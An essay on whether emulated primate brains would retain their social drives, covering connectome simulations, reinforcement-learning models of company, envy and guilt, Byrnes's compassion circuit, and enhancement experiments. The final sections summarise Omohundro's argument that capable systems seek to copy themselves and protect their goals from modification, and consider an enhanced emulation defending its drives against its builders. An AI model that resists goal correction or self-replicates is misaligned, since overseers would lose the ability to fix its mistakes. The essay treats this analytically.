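The difficulty is timescale. The model's time constant is 20 milliseconds, so a neuron that is 7 mV above rest and about to fire decays to about 0.0003 mV above rest within a fifth of a second after its input stops. Ten minutes is 30,000 time constants, so the model can carry information across such a gap only if neurons keep exciting one another in a loop.

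Hoopfer and colleagues consider three possible explanations: a loop, a long-lasting neuromodulator, and a slow change inside individual cells. P1 neurons didn't stay active after the light went off, so any loop must run through other neurons.

In female flies, lasting aggression doesn't seem to depend on the loop that a reader of the connectome would suspect of sustaining it. Two cell types, aIPg and pC1d, can each cause aggression, and they excite each other. *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* (2025) reports that 30 seconds of activity in aIPg made females more aggressive for at least ten minutes. But neither cell type stayed active during that time, and silencing pC1d didn't significantly reduce the effect.

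A slow chemical could produce such a state without any neuron remaining active. Suppose that a signal reaches the model neuron through 130 synapses. It raises the voltage by at most 5.6 mV, and the neuron doesn't fire. Now suppose that a burst of P1 activity releases a chemical that lowers the neuron's threshold by 2 mV and then fades with a time constant of 30 minutes. After t minutes, the threshold in millivolts above rest is

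7 − 2e^(−t/30).

The signal can fire the neuron while this value is below 5.6 mV, which lasts about 11 minutes. The 2 mV and the 30 minutes are invented, but the example shows how a calm fly and an aggressive one can have the same wiring diagram. Adding the chemical to the model would take one more equation, but it is hard to find out which neurons release it, which ones respond, and how fast it fades.

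In their preprint, Berg and colleagues treat simulating the circuits that differ between the sexes as work for the near future. A convincing simulation would need at least two flies. The same song should drive the male's P1 neurons and the female's mating response, and a male should stay readier to fight for minutes after meeting a female. To avoid building another digital sphinx, the experimenters would also have to keep the lunges and wing movements out of the trained controllers.

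### How much the wiring carries

The case that social drives lie mainly in the wiring rests mostly on the fly. Male and female flies differ greatly in their social behaviour, and they also differ in hundreds of cell types that only one sex has. These types form a connected network in the part of the brain that selects actions, and activating a few cells at its centre makes males court and fight. Even in the worm, the pair of cells called RMG stands out in the wiring diagram, and killing that pair stops the worms from gathering.

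Comparing the sexes can't isolate the effect of wiring, though, because males and females also differ in chemistry. Two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, control much of the difference in how their neurons grow. Berg and colleagues found more than 1,500 neurons that showed no difference in form between the sexes, even though one or both genes seem to be active in them. In some of these neurons, the genes may regulate something other than wiring. Neurons of one such type fire spontaneously at different rates in males and females, although their connections look the same.

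Wiring seems to settle which social behaviours an animal is capable of and what sets them off. How strongly the animal is inclined to them, and whether it is inclined to them now, can depend on things the wiring doesn't show. If monkeys are similar, a macaque's connectome might be enough to tell her from an orangutan but not from a more timid macaque. To copy her motives, the builders would also need:

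- The version and working strength of each receptor, as well as its location. Sequencing her genome would be a cheap start.
- A map of the chemicals that act outside synapses, including which neurons release them and which respond.
- The threshold and spontaneous firing rate of each type of neuron.
- The conditions that open and close existing connections, such as the inhibition that kept the male fly's visual pathway shut.
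- The slow processes that turn a brief event into minutes of altered behaviour. If the builders lost only her state at the moment of the scan, the copy would be like a macaque whose mood had passed. If they left out the process itself, she could never get into that mood again.

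## Computational models of social motivation

A wiring diagram leaves out much of what a social drive depends on, so some researchers model the drive directly. They write it as a formula and work out how an animal or program following it would behave. Most of these models use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that bring reward. The designers have to specify what counts as reward. For a social drive, it could be company itself, a fair share, or another animal's apparent happiness, and each choice produces different behavior.

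### Company as a need

Food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a general definition of reward. They describe the body's state by a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal value, or set point, written h*. The drive is the distance from the set points:

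D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m control how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Their paper covers only physical needs, but the formula extends easily to company. Let h be the amount of company a macaque has had recently, let her set point be 6 units, and let n = 4 and m = 2. If company is her only need, her drive D is the square of her shortfall. If she has had 2 units, her drive is 16. One more unit lowers it to 9, a reward of 7. If she has had 5 units, one more brings a reward of only 1, and a unit beyond the set point brings −1. Other unmet needs reduce the reward of company. If she has had 2 units of company and is also 4 units short of food, her drive is about 22.6, and one more unit of company brings a reward of about 4.3 instead of 7.

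Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided it values early rewards more than late ones. Without that preference, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever happens in between. A macaque that didn't prefer early rewards would therefore be indifferent between seeing her sister today and seeing her after a month alone.

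The model also explains why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received the same signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, which showed that they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to do the same. A macaque with a need for company might similarly learn to move towards her sister before the group spread out to feed.

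The neuroscientists Gillian Matthews and Kay Tye proposed in 2019 that animals regulate company in this way. *Individual differences in social homeostasis* describes their model as having three parts: a detector that measures social contact, a control centre that compares it with a set point, and an effector that changes behaviour to correct the difference. Very severe or prolonged experiences can move the set point. *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis*, a February 2026 review, argues that moving the set point repeatedly would be a disadvantage in a changing environment, and adds a range of contact that the animal tolerates. In the formula, the drive would be zero anywhere in that range.

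Several experiments support the idea that social contact is a need. In *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016) used light to activate a group of dopamine neurons in the brainstem of mice. The mice became more interested in company but avoided the place where this happened, as expected if the neurons signal a lack of company rather than the pleasure of having it. Activating the isolation neurons that Liu and colleagues found in the mouse hypothalamus had the same two effects.

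Liu and colleagues' results also depart from the simple formula. The mice's need for company stopped growing after about five days alone, whereas the squared shortfall would keep rising as long as h kept falling. The isolation neurons' activity can't be the drive D itself, because it stopped long before the mice had had enough company. Activating these neurons before a reunion made the mice seek more company afterwards, and longer activation had a larger effect. One explanation is that some other part of the brain adds up how long the neurons have been active. If so, an emulation would have to reproduce that running total as well as the neurons.

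Even a corrected model would describe only part of affiliation, because it treats a companion as something that satisfies a need, much as food does. A macaque that followed the model would go to her sister when lonely and leave when satisfied, without caring whether her sister enjoyed the visit.

### Envy and guilt in learning agents

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for people who care how their own payoff compares with everyone else's. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built it into learning programs at DeepMind. If N players receive payoffs r₁ to r_N, player i's utility is

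Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N−1)) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(N−1)) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over the other players. The first sum measures how far others are ahead and the second how far they are behind, so α works like envy and β like guilt. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose an envious player has 10 apples and another player has 20, with each apple worth one point. The envious player's utility is its own points minus 5 times the gap, or 10 − 5 × 10 = −40. In Hughes and colleagues' games, a player can fine another, which takes 1 point from the player who fines and 50 from the target. After a fine, the payoffs are 9 and −30. The envious player is now ahead, so the gap is multiplied by only 0.05, and its utility rises to 9 − 0.05 × 39, or about 7, even though both players have fewer points.

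The guilt penalty is comparatively small, at 0.05 per step for being one apple ahead, but it accumulates. Players in a video game collect apples at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that fade over time instead of the payoffs at each instant. An apple therefore keeps counting for many steps after a player eats it. If the running total keeps 97% of its value at each step (an illustrative figure) and the others eat nothing meanwhile, the guilt from one apple adds up to 0.05/0.03, or about 1.7, which is more than the apple was worth.

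The researchers tested groups of five programs, which started with no knowledge of the games and saw only the part of the map around them. In the game Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if somebody leaves it to clear waste from the water supply, and whoever does this has less time to eat. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch the players strip bare never recovers. Ordinary learning programs did badly in both games.

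Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five programs regularly cleaned and the whole group ate, but it helped only slightly in Harvest. Envy didn't help in Cleanup but worked in Harvest, where even one envious program among five could protect the apples by fining greedy ones. But the group lost a great deal to fines. Selfish programs could exploit guilty ones, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

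When the researchers delayed the envy or guilt signal, its benefit disappeared. The damage from greed comes long after the greedy act, so a learning program has trouble connecting the two. An immediate unpleasant signal helps it learn which act to avoid. If a fault in the simulation delayed an emulated macaque's social rewards, she might have normal drives but fail to learn from them.

In simpler two-player games, guilty programs gave away their own apples, and envious ones destroyed a richer player's apples without gaining anything. These programs have social motives in the functional sense, though they inherited none from an animal. It is much more doubtful that the formula describes monkeys, because the evidence that animals mind inequity at all is weak.

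Hughes and colleagues also gave their programs direct access to every other player's running total of rewards, which no monkey has. A macaque has to infer how her sister is doing from a face, a cry or a posture, and that information must somehow reach her own hypothalamus.

### Reading another animal's feelings

Steven Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes how a brain could do this. Byrnes writes about humans but thinks a similar circuit may exist even in rodents. As with the thought of her sister, the steering subsystem has to react to a concept that the macaque learned during her life. In Byrnes's proposal, the brain manages this by reusing what she has learned about her own feelings. For pain, the process would go like this:

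1. While the macaque is paying attention to her own body, a learned predictor finds out which patterns in her cortex go with pain. It learns only at such times.
2. Innate detectors in her brainstem respond to the sight, sound, touch or smell of a conspecific (another member of her species). They trigger what Byrnes first called a "thinking of a conspecific" flag and, since April 2026, has called the social attention reflex.
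3. For a fraction of a second, the reflex draws her attention to the other animal and away from her own body. Her concept of pain can now respond to what she sees. If her sister is limping, the concept becomes weakly active, and the predictor signals pain.
4. The reflex also opens a gate that lets this signal through to the steering subsystem. Because the gate opens only during the reflex, the signal there means that the other animal seems to be in pain.

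Byrnes distinguishes this from empathy in the usual sense. The macaque only needs to associate a limp with pain, which she could have learned to do from limping herself. She needn't imagine being her sister or share her sister's pain for more than a moment. The circuit also can't respond directly to what her sister sees or believes, because the steering subsystem has signals for pain and fear but none for most things in the world.

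The predictor must pause its learning while she watches her sister. Otherwise it would learn that her sister's injuries don't hurt her, and it would gradually stop responding to them. An emulation without this pause might start with normal sympathy and slowly lose it, and a short test would miss the loss.

Two more quantities turn the signal into a reward. One is a setting that ranges from friend to enemy and determines whether another's pain feels bad or good. Byrnes suggests that it moves towards friend when thoughts of an individual coincide with good things, such as food. The other is arousal, a brief surge of alertness that reflects how much is at stake. People can like a neighbour and a boss equally but react more strongly to the boss's mood.

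### A groupmate, a rival and a keeper

A simple formula for this reward is

R = g × a × s × v.

Here g is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed, a is arousal from 0 to 1, s runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and v runs from −1 for obvious suffering to 1 for obvious pleasure. Suppose our macaque sees three individuals hurt themselves equally badly, so v is −0.6 each time. The other values are invented.

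| Who is hurt | g | a | s | Reward to the macaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.24 |
| A rival | 1 | 0.9 | −0.5 | +0.27 |
| The keeper, if he triggers the reflex | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.07 |
| The keeper, if he doesn't | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The same circuit produces compassion for the sister and spite towards the rival. The rival's pain has the larger effect because the rival arouses her more.

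Multiplying arousal by the friend-or-enemy setting is a simplification. Byrnes says that arousal scales the reaction and the setting determines its direction, but that very high arousal can also be unpleasant by itself. He expects the brain to represent friend and enemy with two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as it does hunger and fullness, rather than with a single number.

Under this formula, a macaque with this drive could escape her sister's pain without helping. Helping brings v back towards zero, but she could also close the gate by looking away, or lower a by coming to see her sister as unimportant. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) lists these escapes for people, along with seeing the sufferer as an enemy or deciding that the person is really fine. Byrnes thinks it is harder to explain why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than why they look away. His partial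 answers are that people like to be seen as compassionate, that anxiety forces their attention back, and that they have a separate drive to think about and spend time with others. If macaques lack the desire to be seen as compassionate, their sympathy could be easier to switch off than ours.

### The wish to be admired

Byrnes also claims that the same circuit makes people want admiration. The circuit fires most strongly when someone else catches our attention, for instance by making eye contact, turning to face us or saying hello. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about us, so the feelings that the circuit detects and rewards us for are very often about us. A person whose friends look pleased at such moments learns to want to please them.

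*Social drives 1* gives names to the four kinds of reward that this produces.

| | The other isn't thinking about me | The other is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: I want my friend to be happy | Approval reward: I want my friend to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: I enjoy my enemy's suffering | Provocation reward: I want to pick a fight |

Byrnes thinks sympathy and the wish for approval often differ in strength within the same person, even if one circuit produces both. He explains this by when the circuit fires. Someone who hardly reacts to people across the room, but reacts strongly to eye contact, will get most of the circuit's rewards while others are attending to her, so she will end up caring more about approval than about others' welfare.

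This derivation may not work for rhesus macaques, which use a direct stare as a threat. If our macaque's circuit fires most strongly when another monkey stares at her, the feelings it detects will mostly be hostile, and she may learn to avoid attention. She might learn to want approval more easily while being groomed, since the groomer is close, calm and attending to her. A macaque could therefore have the whole circuit and still care about approval only from the few animals that groom her.

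Byrnes proposes a separate drive for dominance, which would use a similar circuit to detect when another animal seems afraid or submissive and make that rewarding. He points out a flaw, which is that the circuit would also reward someone for watching a friend submit to a bully who was threatening them both. He suggests that the circuit might shut off whenever the observer is afraid too. On this account, our macaque's copy would enjoy being feared even when being feared brought her no food.

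### Would a keeper or a program count?

The table's two rows for the keeper differ only in whether he triggers the macaque's social attention reflex. This difference matters a great deal for an emulation, because it might mostly meet people or other programs. None of the theories settles the question, but they suggest what the answer depends on.

Innate detectors are crude, and Byrnes thinks the visual ones respond to fairly simple patterns of shape and movement, so they produce both false positives and false negatives. People feel for teddy bears, and Byrnes counts Google engineer Blake Lemoine's attempt to help the chatbot LaMDA as the same kind of mistake. People can also fail to react to other people, for example when they notice only a person's deformities and not the face. A keeper has a face, a voice and hands that can groom, so he might well trigger some of a macaque's detectors,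 even though he smells and moves differently from a macaque.

Learning can extend the reflex so that even the thought of an absent companion triggers it. A copy of an adult that had spent years with her keeper might therefore react to his name, or to a simulated figure that behaved like him. A program that only exchanged text or data with the copy would have no face, touch or smell, so it would not trigger the reflex at first. It might come to trigger it if it also controlled a body that the copy could see and touch.

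A reader's comment on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* proposes a more general way for animals to recognise other agents. Young animals learn early that some things don't move as simple physical rules predict, and the reader suggests that they could learn to recognise agents largely from this, without a dedicated innate circuit. A program without a face might then count as an agent if it acted unpredictably and seemed to pursue its own ends. But recognising an agent doesn't entail caring about it, and Byrnes would say that social reward still needs an innate source.

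Triggering the sympathy circuit may also differ from satisfying the need for company. *Companion animals support human wellbeing and health*, a June 2026 paper, applies social homeostasis to people and their pets, which implies that one species can meet another's social need. In mice, however, Liu and colleagues' isolation and reunion neurons responded specifically to separation from sisters and reunion with them. Meeting an unfamiliar female, a castrated male or a pup did not produce the same activity. If macaques are like this, even other emulated macaques might not relieve the copy's loneliness until she knew them.

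Even if a keeper did trigger the reflex, the emulated macaque could misread him, because she would interpret his face as she would another macaque's. Rhesus macaques bare their teeth when they submit, so she might take a friendly smile for fear. If Byrnes is right about the dominance circuit, she might even enjoy his apparent fear.

### Evidence and objections

Byrnes is sure that animals have innate detectors for their own species, because nearly all animals behave in special ways towards their own kind. He is also sure that learned predictors extend these reactions. He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and learning that lets the brain read another's feelings, but considers the compassion and spite circuit speculative. Nobody has identified the friend-or-enemy neurons, and he guesses at their location. In May 2026 he rewrote much of the explanation to remove what he called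 errors and muddled thinking.

The behavioural evidence from animals is suggestive at best. Byrnes cites one experiment in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and another in which rats freed a trapped rat only if they were friendly towards it. He concedes that his circuit isn't needed to explain either result, because rats may make a particular squeak when they are happy, and other rats may find that squeak rewarding. He also found no evidence that rats go out of their way to harm a rat they dislike, which they should do if they have the spiteful half of the circuit.

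Byrnes guesses that the predictor for another's feelings lies in the cingulate cortex or one of several other areas. Losing it could explain why Basile and colleagues' monkeys with cingulate damage, which Byrnes doesn't discuss, formed no new preference for feeding a partner. Basile and colleagues suggest that the monkeys could no longer connect a reward with its recipient, which explains the result equally well.

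Readers have raised several objections. One argued that thinking "she is happy" resembles the thought "I am happy" but not the feeling of happiness, so a predictor trained on real happiness might not respond to it. Byrnes answered that the thoughts only need to overlap, just as thinking about oneself juggling and thinking about someone else juggling both involve the idea of juggling. The reader also worried that people could reward themselves all day by imagining that their friends were happy. Byrnes replied that what we know limits what we can believe, and that people do sometimes fool themselves like this. He declined to explain part of his reasoning because he didn't want to publish details of how the brain's algorithms work.

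Another reader suggested that someone who saw no faces for months might lose the connection between others' pain and their own concept of pain, and become a psychopath. If so, the same might happen to our macaque's copy, who is alone in her room. Byrnes doubted that the change would happen so fast, since adults can still understand memories from decades earlier, but he said his theory makes no firm prediction about it.

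The exchange most damaging to the theory is in the comments on *Social drives 1*. A reader listed cases that don't fit a simple friend-or-enemy setting, such as envying a friend's award or admiring a rival. In a survey in Afghanistan, 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them. Byrnes replied that envy isn't a social drive, and that the setting can flip within a second or two as attention moves between aspects of a person. The reader complained that Byrnes seemed to be "adding more gears" to the theory as he went along.

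When a reader proposed psychological experiments, Byrnes doubted that they would settle anything, because he could explain almost any result after the fact. If people with stage fright looked at the audience's eyes more, he could say that eye contact causes the fright. If they looked less, he could say that they were avoiding it. Ordinary observations of behaviour can therefore hardly support the theory, but experiments on neurons could. Byrnes suggests finding an innate detector, such as the one for faces, and studying each group of cells that it sends signals to.

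### The juice test

The models can at least be given the two choices about juice that Michael Platt's macaques made. In each choice, the monkey's own share was the same whichever option it picked, so only its attitude to its partner's juice should affect the decision. Each drink counts as 1 point.

| Choice | What the monkeys preferred | Inequity aversion | Compassion circuit, with the partner as a friend |
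|---|---|---|---|
| Partner drinks, or nobody does | Partner drinks | Nobody drinks (0 against −α) | Partner drinks |
| Monkey drinks alone, or both drink | Monkey drinks alone | Both drink (1 against 1 − β) | Both drink |

Inequity aversion predicts the opposite of both choices. An envious monkey with no juice should prefer that its partner have none either, and a guilty monkey should prefer to drink together. The compassion circuit correctly predicts the first choice. It could also predict the second if a partner drinking at the same time felt like a competitor, making s negative, but Byrnes's reader objected to this kind of adjustment. The need for company predicts no preference, because the partner sat nearby whichever option the monkey chose.

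These failures don't rule out a more complicated formula, and the monkeys may have had habits that none of the models covers. But the failures matter to the builders of a partial copy, who would have to write its social reward themselves. If they chose Fehr and Schmidt's formula because it makes software cooperate, the copy would offer to share when it had a drink and begrudge its partner one when it had none. Our macaque would probably do the opposite in both cases.

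## Whether the drives would survive enhancement

Even a copy that starts with all of an animal's social drives might not keep them for long, because Templeton was probably right that experimenters would soon try to improve it. They could run it faster, give it more memory, start many copies, edit it directly or add neurons. Each of these could change what the copy wants in a different way.

### Speed, memory, copies and edits

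Running a copy faster is the mildest change. The computer applies the same rule to the brain's state, only faster, so the drives themselves should stay the same. But the copy's social contact would change. At a thousand times normal speed, a keeper's one-second gesture would last almost 17 minutes for our macaque's copy, probably too slow to trigger any innate detector that responds to movement. If he visited for an hour a day, she would wait more than two and a half years between visits. Her simulated body would have to speed up too. Otherwise, a surge of stress hormone that should clear in an hour would last for six weeks of her time.

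More memory would affect an emulated primate's motives through what it remembered about others. Capuchins and chimpanzees are more generous to those that have been generous to them, so an emulation that never forgot a favour might be unusually loyal. It might also remember every bite, and rhesus macaques already rarely make peace after a fight.

Making many copies of an emulation leaves each copy's drives unchanged but puts the copies in competition. Suppose someone starts a thousand copies of our macaque in one enclosure with her sister. They would all want to groom the same sister, and each would expect a middle-ranking female's share of the food. With no family to back them up, they would probably have to fight over rank. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argues that capable systems will want to copy themselves because their copies can pursue the same goal. That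 makes sense for Omohundro's example of a robot that values chess wins, if it values a copy's wins as much as its own. But a macaque wants to get to the food first herself, so she would treat a copy that got there before her as a rival.

Direct editing is the only kind of enhancement that can target a drive, but it can also have effects the editor didn't intend. When Platt's group gave macaques oxytocin, the monkeys became more generous in one kind of choice and more selfish in another.

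### How the human brain grew

The effect of adding neurons is harder to predict, but human evolution provides one example. Counts of cell nuclei described in Herculano-Houzel (2013), a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution*, show that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. The predicted figure for a chimpanzee is 28 billion. In rodents, neurons get bigger as brains gain more of them, so a brain with ten times the neurons is about 35 times as large, compared with only 10 or 11 times in primates. The human brain therefore looks like a scaled-up primate brain.

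The parts of the brain also grew together. Across mammals, the cerebellum has about four neurons for every one in the cortex, and humans fit this pattern. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, humans also have the expected ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain, excluding the cerebellum.

People still compete for status, form lasting attachments and feel distress at others' pain. They also do things that no experiment has found in monkeys or apes, such as applying the same moral rule to strangers and themselves. So a primate brain can triple its neurons without losing its social drives, although it expresses those drives very differently.

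But this evidence is biased, because we see only the lineage that survived. Natural selection acted at every step, so animals whose drives stopped working left few descendants. An engineer who tripled a chimpanzee's cortex in one step would be making a single attempt, and we can't tell from the human example how often such attempts fail.

### Changes in brain chemistry

Evolution may also have adjusted the drives while it enlarged the brain. *A neurochemical hypothesis for the origin of hominids* (Raghanti, Edler and colleagues, 2018) compared signalling chemicals in the striatum, which helps regulate social behaviour. Vechnaya Molodost (2018), a Russian science site, reports that the tissue came from 38 individuals of six species, including humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and macaques.

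Great apes and humans both had higher levels of serotonin and neuropeptide Y than monkeys, but only humans also had much more dopamine and less acetylcholine. This was not the steady rise from monkeys to apes to humans that Raghanti had expected (UPI, 2018). Raghanti and colleagues think the human combination makes people more sensitive to social cues and more inclined to conform, empathise and help.

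Raghanti and colleagues also think the change came early. Kent State University's *Dramatic Change in Brain Chemistry May Have Initiated Human Evolution* links it to *Ardipithecus ramidus*, which lived about 4.4 million years ago. Early human ancestors had brains no bigger than a chimpanzee's, but *Ardipithecus* males had already lost the large canine teeth that other male primates use to threaten each other. If the team is right, human ancestors evolved to be less aggressive before their cortex grew.

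The date is guesswork because fossils don't preserve dopamine. The link to behaviour is also indirect, since the study measured tissue from dead animals and people that had lived very different lives. The review *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities Than Brain Anatomy* describes dopamine levels as rising alongside cortex size, not before it. It adds that the human prefrontal cortex receives more dopamine input than a chimpanzee's or a macaque's.

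For an engineer, whether brain size or social temperament changed first matters less than how the two combine. No living primate has a human-sized cortex and a chimpanzee's dopamine system, so human behaviour is weak evidence about what such an animal would be like. But if social temperament can change without a change in brain size, builders could in principle adjust it separately, before or after adding neurons.

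### Monkeys with human genes

Researchers have tried to make monkeys' brains more like ours by giving the monkeys human genes. In *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2019) used a virus to add extra copies of MCPH1, a gene that affects brain growth. Children with damaged versions of it are born with very small heads. The team produced 11 modified monkeys, including three second-generation fetuses, and five lived long enough for repeated brain scans.

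The modified monkeys' brains developed more slowly than those of ordinary monkeys, as human brains do. Their cortical grey matter reached its peak volume an average of 164 days later. In a memory test, the monkeys saw a coloured shape and had to pick it out again after a delay of up to 32 seconds. The modified monkeys did better at every delay and answered faster, although their brains were no larger.

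The researchers also compared general behaviour in four modified and four ordinary monkeys, and found no difference. They scored nine things: self-injury, repetitive movements, feeding, self-grooming, moving about, resting, and three measures of sleep and waking. None of these involves another monkey, so the modified monkeys could have become much more eager for rank, or lost interest in company, and still scored the same.

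A social test would have been hard to interpret, because people had raised the modified monkeys by hand, while three of the six controls in the brain scans grew up with their mothers. Martin Styner, one of the paper's co-authors, told MIT Technology Review that he had considered taking his name off it. Bing Su, who led the work, agreed that the small number of animals was a limitation.

Su's group later added a different human gene, *SRGAP2C*, to another species of macaque. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) again compared four modified monkeys with four ordinary ones. At three to four years old, the modified monkeys took longer to pick food out of small holes, but at seven to eight they were faster and more successful. They were also less likely to reach straight for food behind a transparent barrier, which suggests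 better self-control. The enhancement would have looked like an impairment if the monkeys had been judged at age three, and a change in social motives might also take years to appear.

One of the fibre tracts that developed differently in these monkeys contributes to vocal and social communication. But the behavioural tests again involved only one monkey at a time, so nobody knows whether the change affected how the animals treated each other.

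An experiment on rodents comes closer to changing the cortex while keeping the drives. The Transmitter's *Is it time to worry about brain chimeras?* describes mouse embryos in which researchers removed the cells that would have formed the forebrain and replaced them with rat stem cells. The rat neurons formed suitable structures and supported navigation. So a forebrain from one species can work with the deeper parts of another's brain, at least if they develop together. However, rats and mice are closely related, and the result concerns navigation rather than social motivation.

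### Better memory and more pain

The best-known enhanced animals are mice with extra NR2B, a part of the receptor that helps neurons strengthen their connections when they are active together. In *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (1999), Tang and colleagues raised its level in the forebrain, which improved the mice's learning and memory. Such mice recognised a familiar object for up to three days, or up to a week if they had lived in more stimulating cages, according to *Differential effects of enrichment on learning and memory function in NR2B transgenic mice* (2001).

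The mice with extra NR2B also suffered more from injuries. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, found that the mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly than usual to inflammation. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* reports a similar increase in a second line of mice, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of how one line was made. The extra NR2B was in the forebrain, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, but not in the spinal cord.

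The anterior cingulate cortex matters for social motives, because macaques seem to need it to form new preferences for feeding a partner. A general boost to memory could affect this region and change how an emulation responds to others. The emulation might learn a companion's needs faster, or it might find a companion's distress harder to bear and avoid it. Nobody has tested either possibility.

In an emulation, an engineer could strengthen learning in the hippocampus alone and leave the cingulate as it was. This would prevent the side effect only if the engineer knew where to expect it, and Wei and colleagues found it by testing the mice for pain.

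### A chimpanzee with three times the cortex

Suppose the builders have an accurate copy of an adult chimpanzee, triple the neurons in its cortex, and leave its hypothalamus unchanged. The table gives rough neuron counts in billions, calculated from Herculano-Houzel's totals and the four-to-one ratio, ignoring the much smaller number of neurons elsewhere.

| Brain | Cortex | Cerebellum | Cerebellar neurons per cortical neuron |
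|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 5.6 | 22.4 | 4 |
| Chimpanzee with tripled cortex | 16.8 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Human | 17 | 69 | 4 |

The enlarged chimpanzee would have about as many cortical neurons as a person, but its brain's proportions would match those of no known primate. The shortage of cerebellar neurons would probably affect its skills more than what it wants. Its wiring might also be wrong. In larger primate cortices, a smaller share of neurons sends fibres to distant regions. The number of these neurons grows as N^0.841, where N is the number of neurons in the cortex, so tripling N should multiply it by about 2.5. Tripling every neuron along with its connections would therefore give the cortex nearly a fifth too many neurons with long fibres.

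The hypothalamus would then receive three times the input. In the simple neuron model that Shiu and colleagues used for the fly, a signal through 100 synapses raises the voltage by 4.3 mV, and the neuron needs a rise of 7 mV to fire. Tripling the synapses would raise it by 12.9 mV, enough to make the neuron fire. A faint thought of a rival that once had no effect could then set off a full reaction. If the connections were inhibitory, the cortex could silence a drive. The builders could make each synapse a third as strong, but this would restore the balance only if the new neurons fired like the old ones.

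Learned attachments would be more fragile than the drives behind them. On Byrnes's theory, the chimpanzee's affection for an ally depends on predictors that learned which patterns of cortical activity go with good company. Adding neurons changes those patterns, so the predictors might not respond to the ally until they had relearned from time with him. Any that had stopped learning in infancy, as the gosling's seems to, might never recover. Adding the neurons a few at a time would give the predictors that can still learn a chance to adjust.

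Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, expects this kind of trouble. In *Algernon's Law* (1996), he proposed that any simple major enhancement of human intelligence is "a net evolutionary disadvantage", since otherwise evolution would already have made it. He later argued that every part of a brain has evolved to work with the other parts as they are. A first change might do no harm, but each additional one takes the brain further outside the range in which evolution tested it. He also warned that someone whose goals shifted gradually might not notice.

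Bostrom has suggested a related test for an enhancement, which is how easily it could have arisen by mutation. Enlarging a chimpanzee's brain passes this test. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use 6 kilocalories a day, so an ape would need about 350 more kilocalories a day to go from 28 to 86 billion neurons, and it probably couldn't get them from its usual diet. An emulation doesn't eat, so this limit doesn't apply to it. But that is no reassurance about the brain's proportions, because an ape's diet has no bearing on whether its hypothalamus could cope with three times the input.

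Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome. People with the syndrome, who lack a small piece of chromosome 7, are extremely sociable, and as children they don't show the usual fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes some of this to a frontal cortex that is of normal size in an otherwise shrunken brain, which gives its signals more influence. If that is right, tripling the chimpanzee's cortex could make it less wary of strangers even if no one altered its drives. But the missing genes may affect social behaviour in other ways. Deacon also held that the human frontal cortex had grown disproportionately large, but a later count found no relative increase in prefrontal neurons in human evolution, as Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark of the Human Brain* (2016) reported.

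### Would it protect its own drives?

By contrast, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) argues that a capable system will protect its goals, because a future version with different goals would act against the present ones. A chess robot would resist an attempt to make it care about checkers too, since it would then play less chess. The paper adds that if designers bury a system's goals in complicated code, the system would try to work out what they are and write them down clearly.

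Yudkowsky and Omohundro disagree less than they seem to, because their arguments apply at different times. The chimpanzee cannot protect its drives while the builders are enlarging its cortex. Afterwards it might defend whatever drives it has, including any that the enlargement distorted. If so, the builders would need to find mistakes early.

An enhanced ape probably would not try to keep all its drives, though. Suppose the builders offer to remove the enlarged chimpanzee's affection for its ally. It can now foresee that it would stop seeking him out, and if it enjoys his company, it should dislike the idea. But if loneliness is as unpleasant for chimpanzees as it seems to be for mice, the chimpanzee might gladly let the builders remove its loneliness. Similarly, many people take drugs to dull pain or curb their appetite, but few would take one to stop loving their children.

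On this reasoning, drives that make something enjoyable are more likely to survive enhancement than drives that work through discomfort. Enjoyment of priority is therefore more likely to survive than distress at another's pain. An animal would be more likely to keep that distress if it valued being the kind of individual who feels it, but there is little evidence that apes do.

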